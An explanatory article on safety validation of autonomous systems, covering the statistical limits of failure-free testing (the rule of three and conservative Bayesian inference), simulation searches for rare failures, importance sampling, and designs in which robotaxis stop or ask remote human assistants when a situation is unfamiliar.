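# Testing autonomous systems against events too rare to sample, and designs that hand unfamiliar situations to human oversight

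## What makes an event too rare to test, and how such systems are built

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, a spacecraft, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Engineers mostly find out whether such a system is safe by running it and counting what goes wrong. This works for common faults, but it works badly for dangers that turn up once in many millions of miles, and not at all for dangers nobody has thought of. Engineers who specialise in safety validation try to cover more of these dangers with statistics, simulation, proofs and records from real use. Because these methods always miss some dangers, designers also give their systems ways to stop, or to call a person, when a situation is unfamiliar.

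On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the same error, in which the software mispredicted the path of a pickup that pointed one way and travelled another. Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions. By the time it filed the recall, its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver.

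The case raises three questions. How often will such a car fail, including in situations that have not yet come up in 10 million miles? Who checks the evidence for the answer, including the simulator and the software that grades the tests? What does the car do when it does not recognise its situation?

### Failure probability

The answer to "how often" is a failure probability: the chance that the system fails in one trip, hour, mile or demand (an occasion on which it has to act), under a stated distribution of conditions. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

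P(fail) = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is everything the surroundings do to the system during one run, such as another driver braking or a pedestrian stepping out. The function f turns those disturbances into a record of the run, and ψ is the safety property, for instance that the car never touches another vehicle. The term in braces is 1 if a run violates the property and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all possible runs, each weighted by how likely it is.

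Those weights are the distribution of conditions, a list of what can happen with a probability for each item. Engineers build it from expert judgment or from data. The failure probability can depend heavily on this distribution, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car fails once in ten million trips on dry roads, once in a million on wet roads and once in a thousand on ice, and 90% of trips are dry, 9.9% wet and 0.1% icy. The failure probability is then about 1.2 in a million, and ice accounts for 84% of it. If the same car moves to a city where 1% of trips are icy, with correspondingly fewer dry ones, its failure probability rises to about 10 in a million.

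If the list leaves out a pickup towed backwards, the calculated probability won't account for it, even though it may add to the real probability.

### Rare events and unprecedented events

A rare event is one that engineers have identified as possible but assigned a very low probability. They can describe it, stage it on a test track and argue about its frequency, but they lack observations of it, so the problem is sampling.

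Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the rarity r of a class of events as minus the base-10 logarithm of its probability, so an event that happens once in a million samples has a rarity of 6. They compare training a neural network on all the driving data with training it only on the dangerous moments. If the ordinary moments contribute nothing on average, both methods train the network toward the same target, but using all the data makes the variance (the noise) in each training step at least 10^r times larger, or at least a million times larger at a rarity of 6. The exact factor depends on the simplifying assumption that ordinary and dangerous moments produce training updates of about the same size, which Liu and Feng expect to hold roughly at the start of training. The problem gets worse as the car becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous moments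 to learn from.

Once engineers can describe a rare event, they can simulate it far more often than it occurs and then weight the results to recover the true failure probability, a technique called importance sampling. But Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that simulation only spares engineers the wait for rare events they already know about, so someone still has to decide which events to include.

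An unprecedented event is one the designers did not describe in advance, so it has no probability, and sampling from the events they did describe will never produce it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) formally define an object, event or state as unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or has one but cannot match the thing to it at run time. They argue that every artificial system is vulnerable to this because someone had to choose its categories beforehand.

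Disaster researchers make much the same distinction. In *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019) separate situational surprise, which is rare but fits existing beliefs about how things work, from fundamental surprise, which refutes those beliefs. People can prepare for a situational surprise if they get advance notice, and they learn from it fairly easily. They cannot say beforehand what to watch for in a fundamental surprise, and advance notice of one is itself the surprise. Learning from it is hard because they have to change their model as well as the numbers in it.

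The Phoenix pickup is near the border between rare and unprecedented events. Waymo called the scenario rare, and anyone who has seen a tow truck could have described it, but Waymo does not say whether anyone at the company had done so. If nobody had, the scenario was unprecedented on the morning of 11 December and only rare by the evening, when engineers could start building tests around it. New scenarios usually become testable this way, so an obvious method is to drive, find failures, fix them, and let the list of known scenarios grow until little is missing.

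Whether that method works depends on how many kinds of surprise exist. Koopman (2018), an engineer who has long worked on self-driving car safety, compares two hypothetical cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals about 1% of them, and after the engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise once per 1.01 million miles. Koopman calls this second pattern a heavy tail.

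Liu and Feng think the shape of the tail is inessential and that the real obstacle is rarity combined with the huge number of variables in traffic. That view is reasonable for training a network on events that engineers can already pick out of the data. But the tail's shape does matter for the drive-and-fix method, because Koopman's two worlds have the same overall rate of surprises and differ only in how that rate is divided among kinds of surprise.

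An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those on which engineers trained or tested the system. It can still be familiar to people, as ice is, even though ice is out-of-distribution for a car trained only on dry and wet roads. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives difficult examples that contain nothing new. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. A person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign around. A detector that looks for strange objects will find none in either scene, because person, pole and sign are all in the training data.

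### Why unforeseen events will keep occurring

Marron and colleagues give five reasons why no design team can foresee everything. First, people invent new objects and systems after the product is in use, and owners do not always install updates. Second, developers short of time or money leave out events they think unlikely and rely on something else, such as help from people nearby. Third, successful products spread to places their developers never studied. Waymo's cars, for example, kept encountering situations they had no script for as the company expanded to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Fourth, busy environments hold too many combinations of conditions to test. Forty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a trillion combinations. Fifth, criminals and hostile states who attack systems look for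 situations the developers did not prepare for.

These reasons are not equally serious. A developer who leaves out an event because it is unlikely has already thought of it, and a larger budget could allow it to be tested. Any one combination of conditions can be described, but there are too many to describe them all. New inventions and attacks are harder to plan for, and attacks also make probability estimates unreliable, since a one-in-a-billion condition is no longer improbable once somebody arranges it. Some failures in unusual situations do not come from a lack of foresight. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that all 4,488 Waymo vehicles had been recalled over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, which any designer could have listed.

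Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced machine learning cannot adapt to a fundamental surprise, because a person has to rebuild the model. Marron and colleagues are more hopeful and think a system can react properly the first time it meets something new, for example by following a general rule to slow down when it cannot make sense of events. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a car can follow this rule without understanding the event or having a description of it, as long as it detects that its existing descriptions no longer fit.

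### The common architecture

Most designs that rely on this idea have the same parts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles and defines most of these parts for cars. The Commission has since amended the regulation, but the description below uses the 2022 text.

The main controller performs the system's task. In a car, it monitors the road, plans manoeuvres, steers and brakes. It works within an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and permitted to run. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of this domain, and the car must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road.

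A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and signals when the system's behaviour or surroundings leave accepted bounds. The Commission requires this function, though not under that name. The car must notice when a condition of its domain no longer holds, anticipate leaving the domain where it can, and diagnose its own faults.

The signal triggers the fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer operate normally. For a car, this is a controlled stop in the safest possible place, with braking limited to 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. The stop puts the car in a minimal risk condition, which the Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The standard example is a stop at the roadside, but Waymo warns passengers that its cars will stop in the road if necessary. An aircraft in flight cannot immediately reach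 such a state, so its designers must create a fallback that keeps it flying.

The last part is the escalation channel, which passes a decision or control to an overseer outside the system. In the Commission's scheme, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, but may not drive the car. Giving advice or confirmation from a distance without steering is usually called remote assistance. The car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, the operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, so it can do this without a person's approval.

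*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The terminology is still changing. A draft amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

An example in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows how these parts work together. A car approaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The street is inside the operational domain, and the main controller detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close. This uncertainty is the signal for the car to send that question to a remote agent. Waymo does not describe a separate monitor, so the controller may produce the signal itself. The agent looks at live camera images and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has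 detected, rewinds the recording if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the agent can propose a path. Meanwhile the car keeps processing sensor data, and the scene may clear before the answer arrives. The software checks the answer against its own data and either drives on or stops. If the car stops, it may later resume by itself, or a roadside crew may have to come and drive it away.

Every step in this sequence depends on the car sending the question. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not watch vehicles continuously and only answer requests the cars start. About 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Koopman doubts that "advice" covers what they do. He argues that if a car cannot tell whether a light is red and the assistant answers wrongly, the car has no realistic way to catch the mistake. He also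 warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in just the situations where they should ask.

The towed pickup would have been a harder test of this architecture than the cones. Waymo's account gives no indication that the street or the weather was outside the operational domain. The software predicted the pickup's path incorrectly. If it also assigned that prediction high confidence, the monitor would not have detected a problem, so the fallback would not have activated and the remote staff would not have been alerted.

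### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how far to trust such a system. Statistical theory gives the amount of failure-free running needed to support a claimed failure probability. Simulation can test whether a failure exists at all through falsification, a search for any failure regardless of its likelihood. It can also find the most likely failure or estimate the failure probability, if the assumed distribution is right. The records of deployed fleets show how often systems failed in the conditions they met. Comparisons of simulators, graders and monitors with independent measurements show whether their results are reliable. A proof establishes what must happen in every case that satisfies its assumptions, and controlled experiments measure whether systems ask for help when they should and how well people respond. Incident reports seldom yield a rate, but they show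 how a failure got past each safeguard, and they are often where a previously undescribed event first appears.

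## What failure-free testing can prove: the statistical limits

### The rule of three

The most direct way to test a failure probability is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. Even if there are none, the true rate may be above zero. Suppose failures arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then

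P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−rt)

When rt equals 3, this chance is about 5%. An engineer who has seen no failures in t hours can therefore reject any rate above 3/t, because a system that bad would pass the test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/t. To support a claimed rate at that confidence level, an engineer needs a failure-free run of about three times the rate's reciprocal, which is the rule of three. The multiplier is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

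A claim of one failure per billion hours needs three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years for a single machine. The rate comes from civil aviation, where it is the limit on catastrophic failures in an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

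### The results of 1993

The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That requirement implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets for such systems would rarely pay for more than ten units.

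Butler and Finelli then looked at two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure probability falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs cut the failure probability from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

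Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, a system that executes once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Testing can't show which figure is right, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

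Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system with a clean record is to stay clean. They start with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives this observer a probability density of t₀·exp(−rt₀) for the rate r. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over that density gives

P(next t hours are failure-free) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

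A system that has run without failure for some period, such as 1,000 hours, has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. For a 95% chance, the failure-free record must be 19 times as long as the run ahead.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is quite this ignorant, so they also consider an observer with real prior beliefs. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

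These results are much less discouraging for systems that act only occasionally. A reactor's shutdown software has to work only when something else goes wrong, so its failure probability is measured per demand. British guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for such software. By the rule of three, showing this rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which engineers can stage. Flight control software, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs every second, so engineers can't test it much faster than it runs in flight.

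In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs were correct. Requirements had also risen. A planned British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's twenty years earlier. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000 on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

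Aviation authorities had responded to the difficulty by prescribing good development practice in their software guidance instead of requiring a reliability figure. Some people later cited the 1993 results to defend this approach. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product and the industry had collected little evidence of how often it produces one. Their objection seems right, because relying on a figure that nobody can demonstrate is no safer when the guidance omits it.

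### How many miles

Road deaths are common enough to make the numbers less extreme. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

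This is the smallest test that could support the claim, and a good car could easily fail it. At the human rate, there would be three deaths on average in 275 million miles. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still have a 78% chance of causing at least one death over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for tests that allow deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers requires enough miles to distinguish two similar rates. For this case, the table below assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

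| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than this, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car is only 5% safer, the 11 billion miles become 215 billion.

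Kalra and Paddock assume that the failure rate stays constant and that the human rate is a known, fixed number. They acknowledge that the second assumption is generous. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The figures also include motorcycles and lorries, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the mileage required.

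Kalra and Paddock's assumed fleet of 100 cars is out of date. At the pace they assumed for each car, the 4,488 cars in Waymo's latest recall would drive 275 million miles in about 100 days and 11 billion in under 12 years. So a large company can now reach 275 million miles, but only with cars that are already carrying the public.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, make the same calculation for New York's yellow taxis. The fleet's 13,437 cars each averaged 70,000 miles a year, and in 2015 they had seven crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless replacement would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. The taxi fleet drives that far in about five months. Koopman and Wagner call their figures optimistic because they assume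 representative testing and random, independent faults. The benchmark is also uncertain, since a count of seven is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about one crash per 65 million miles to one per 330 million.

Car makers use this kind of reasoning. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes how the standard ISO 21448 applies it to automatic emergency braking, which might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers divide the total distance people drive by the number of rear-end collisions, add safety factors, and convert the result into a test distance, assuming that failures occur at a constant rate. For more highly automated cars, the same method gives distances too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of shortening the test and found that all of them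 had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of simulated runs, but it requires a trustworthy distribution of conditions.

### Counting what engineers already believe

The mileages above don't account for anything engineers know before the car reaches the road. The 95% confidence behind them, from the rule of three, means that a system worse than the claimed rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. To calculate that chance, an assessor has to start from a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate held before testing.

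Bayesian statisticians usually express the prior as a curve that assigns a probability to every possible rate. Few assessors can justify a complete curve, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the curve's shape. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Povyakalo and others have developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

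Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for three numbers. The first is the engineering goal ε, the failure rate the designers aimed for. The second is θ, the probability before road testing that the car meets this goal. The third is a lower limit on any car's failure rate, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. An assessor might base θ on the record of similar products that went through similar checks. A simple safety subsystem that only brings the car to a stop would help justify θ, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

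Infinitely many priors fit these three numbers. To find the worst one for a car with a clean record, consider where the probability could sit. The share θ belongs to rates that meet the goal, and the least favourable place for it is exactly at ε, the worst rate that still qualifies. The remaining share does most damage just above p, the rate the assessor wants to claim. A car slightly worse than p does not deserve the claim but is the undeserving car most likely to survive the test. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

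θ·exp(−εn) / [ θ·exp(−εn) + (1−θ)·exp(−pn) ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They set the claim p to the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal ε to a hundredth of that. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets the goal. The odds that it does start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by exp(p−ε), so the required number of miles, n, satisfies exp((p−ε)n) = 19/9. This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million miles.

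An assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost exactly what the rule of three requires, while one who is already 95% sure needs none. All of the saving comes from the prior belief, which in this example is that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and nobody could confirm that by driving. The method makes this dependence on the prior explicit instead of hiding it in the shape of a distribution. No number of failure-free miles will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing the car is any safer than that.

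By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death means the assessor who was 90% sure would need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The worst prior now puts that 90% at the lowest death rate the researchers allow, one per 10¹⁵ miles. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so one death wipes out nearly all of the assessor's initial confidence.

Conservative assumptions can also produce optimistic results. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another. An assessor who calculates the expected failure rate using the prior that minimises confidence in a bound will get an answer that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with failure records. They consider software that decides whether a car should intervene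 in a dangerous situation. The software can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but a coarse log records only that it failed. An assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that does not require proof of safety over a vehicle's whole life before release. A company deploys a few cars, calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance that they will run without failure for a limited period, and deploys more as they accumulate failure-free driving. This limits the early risk, though the public still bears it.

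### Conditions, independence and updates

All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a test may understate the risk when the distribution of conditions in the simulator differs from the real one. Road tests have the same problem if they take place on other roads or in another season. For the invented car that fails mostly on ice, about 2.5 million failure-free trips in the first city would support a claim of its true failure probability there, but would not reveal that the probability is eight times higher in the icier city. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

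The formulas also treat every mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this as a coarse model, because driving software responds to a stream of stimuli and not to miles. Consecutive miles share the weather, the traffic and often the road. In an extreme case, ten cars with identical software drive in convoy and always succeed or fail together. Their 275 million miles then count as only 27.5 million independent miles, and the confidence in human-level safety falls from 95% to 26%. Real fleets are far less correlated than this, but cars that circle the same few districts still provide less evidence than the same number of independent miles would.

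Companies most often break the assumption that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so testing alone can confirm a fix only if the new version also runs for a long time. On a strict reading, every update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Suppose the 4,488 cars drive around the clock at 25 miles per hour and the company updates them every month. Each version then covers about 81 million miles. Even if no car ever kills anyone, the company can be at most 59% confident that any given version matches the human death rate.

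Discarding the whole record seems excessive when an update changes very little, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95% confidence in human-level safety under the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record carries over and it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the old version's total.

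That last figure follows from the assessor's starting beliefs, though it looks absurd. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met a very demanding goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs gives a 20% chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just bad enough to fail the claim. Clean miles by the old version don't rule this out, and enough of them make it look more likely, because a nearly perfect car is the best explanation for a very long clean record. The same numbers apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

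Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason why a test record might still apply after the driving software is updated. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same, the overall accident rate may hardly change. They offer this only as a first approximation, since new driving software makes new mistakes and the subsystem may not catch them.

Koopman, Kane and Black argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that a car repaired until it passes a set of simulated tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Engineers need new tests to learn anything about other bugs.

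### The share of surprises still unseen

The record for ordinary software suggests that repairs soon stop removing much of the danger, because bugs that show up often get fixed early and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew faster than the estimated mean time to failure, rising from 22 times that estimate after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

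This is the heavy tail Koopman describes, with bugs in place of traffic situations. The rule of three still formally holds. If an unchanged system runs long enough in unchanged conditions without failing, the rule puts an upper bound on the combined rate of all its failures, including kinds nobody has imagined. But such a run is hard to get. Koopman's heavy-tailed car still meets a surprise about every million miles after all its fixes. To show a rate of one surprise per ten million miles, it would have to drive 30 million miles without meeting any, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

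Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have yet to see. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has recorded n surprises and sorted them into kinds, and N₁ of those kinds have come up exactly once. The probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then approximately

P(next surprise is new) ≈ N₁ / n

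To see why, let kind i make up a share pᵢ of all surprises. After n surprises, the chance that the next one is the first of kind i is pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ, and the chance that kind i has appeared exactly once is n·pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. For rare kinds, 1−pᵢ is close to 1, so the second expression is about n times the first. Summing each expression over all kinds gives the estimate.

In both of Koopman's worlds, a fleet encounters about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, N₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, is almost certainly zero, and the engineers can conclude that they have seen nearly everything. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the next surprise has a 99% chance of being a new kind. The engineers can distinguish the two worlds only by counting how many surprises are repeats.

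Engineers therefore have to keep logging a situation after they have fixed it. If they stop logging each kind once the car can handle it, every kind will have a count of one and the estimate will be useless. They also have to decide what counts as the same kind. A pickup towed backwards and a van towed backwards could be one kind or two, and finer categories produce more kinds seen only once, which makes the estimate more pessimistic. The estimate measures only how often new surprises will occur, so a fleet whose unseen share is just 1% may still have its worst accident in that 1%. It also assumes that the mix of surprises stays the same, so it makes no allowance for a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet.

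## Simulation experiments that search for rare failures

In a simulator, engineers can test a car on ice as often as they like without waiting for winter. Corso and colleagues divide this kind of testing into three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure.

The answers can differ widely. Falsification may find a crash that requires a coincidence so unlikely that no car will ever encounter it. If a car can crash in a million different ways, each with a probability of one in a trillion, an engineer who counts only the most likely crash will underestimate the total risk by a factor of a million.

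### Finding failures

A random search rarely finds a failure in a good system, so engineers score each run by how close it came to failure. The usual score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles. A search program adjusts the disturbances to shrink this gap until the vehicles collide.

In traffic, finding a failure can be too easy, because another car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a higher score. Here the program controls the system's surroundings. At each time step it picks a disturbance and adds the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to its score. At the end it gets a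 bonus if the system failed, or loses points in proportion to the distance by which the system missed failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure earns the highest score if the penalty for missing is large enough.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, supplied prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the researchers could not read. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to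 a promising moment and try other continuations.

Lee and colleagues tested encounters involving two aircraft and encounters involving three. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and searched for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Engineers can use the same comparison after any software update to look for failures that the old version did not have. The team reported the near-collisions to the ACAS X developers during its design. The method identified specific encounters for the developers to study, but it did not estimate how often ACAS X would fail.

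Until recently, researchers had tried these searches mostly on simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared random errors with those found by two search methods, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model (a type of generative network) that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous 30% of the error patterns it produced.

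Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that the collision rate in the scenario is below about one in 670. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300. Neither of these last two results estimates the truck's failure rate, because both programs had learned to produce dangerous errors.

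Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find likely failures, but its collisions were much less likely under the assumed error distribution than those from the diffusion model. It also kept finding the same kind of crash, a problem known as mode collapse. Warner and colleagues noticed it adding errors in an unhelpful direction before the cut-in. Such a search can find a failure quickly without finding the most likely one, and its users may be unable to tell that a likelier one exists. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, though each took about 20 times as much computing. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time, and Warner and colleagues blamed the planner for the other five.

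Engineers can also use the failures to improve the system. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steer a diffusion model of traffic towards collisions while penalising behaviour that departs from real driving data. Their method improved collision discovery by 9% over the best rival on one dataset and by up to 21% on another. Retraining the driving software on the scenarios they found made it more robust.

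### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability, the simplest method is plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo. Engineers draw N trips from the natural distribution of conditions and calculate the share that fail. If the true failure probability is P, the typical relative error is

√( (1−P) / (N·P) )

According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10^−r to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) runs. A one-in-a-million probability therefore takes about 100 million runs.

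In importance sampling, engineers draw the trips from a more dangerous distribution q and give each run a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the natural probability of the conditions x. The estimate is

P̂(fail) = (1/N) · Σ 1{ run i fails } · w(xᵢ)

A condition that is 900 times more common in the simulator than in reality gets a weight of 1/900. On average, this weighting cancels the oversampling, because q(x)·w(x) = p(x), where q(x) and p(x) are the condition's probabilities in the simulator and in reality, and w(x) is its weight.

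The invented car from earlier fails once in a thousand trips on ice, once in a million on wet roads and once in ten million on dry roads. In reality, 0.1% of its trips are icy. Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 trips, 90% of them icy, 5% wet and 5% dry. About 90 of the 90,000 icy trips will fail. Icy trips are 900 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each of these failures counts as 1/900 of a failure. Together they count as 0.1, and dividing by 100,000 gives a failure rate of one in a million trips. Plain sampling would need about 76 million trips to produce 90 failures.

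The true probability is 1.19 in a million, so this estimate is too low, even though 90 failures suggest an error of only about 10%. The missing part comes from the wet and dry trips, which have 5,000 runs each and will almost certainly show no failure. A dry trip will fail in about one of every 2,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. Dry trips have a weight of 18, so that one failure will raise the estimate to about 150 times the true value. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to exactly the true probability over all repetitions. But nearly every repetition gives an estimate that is too low, and the engineers cannot tell this from their data.

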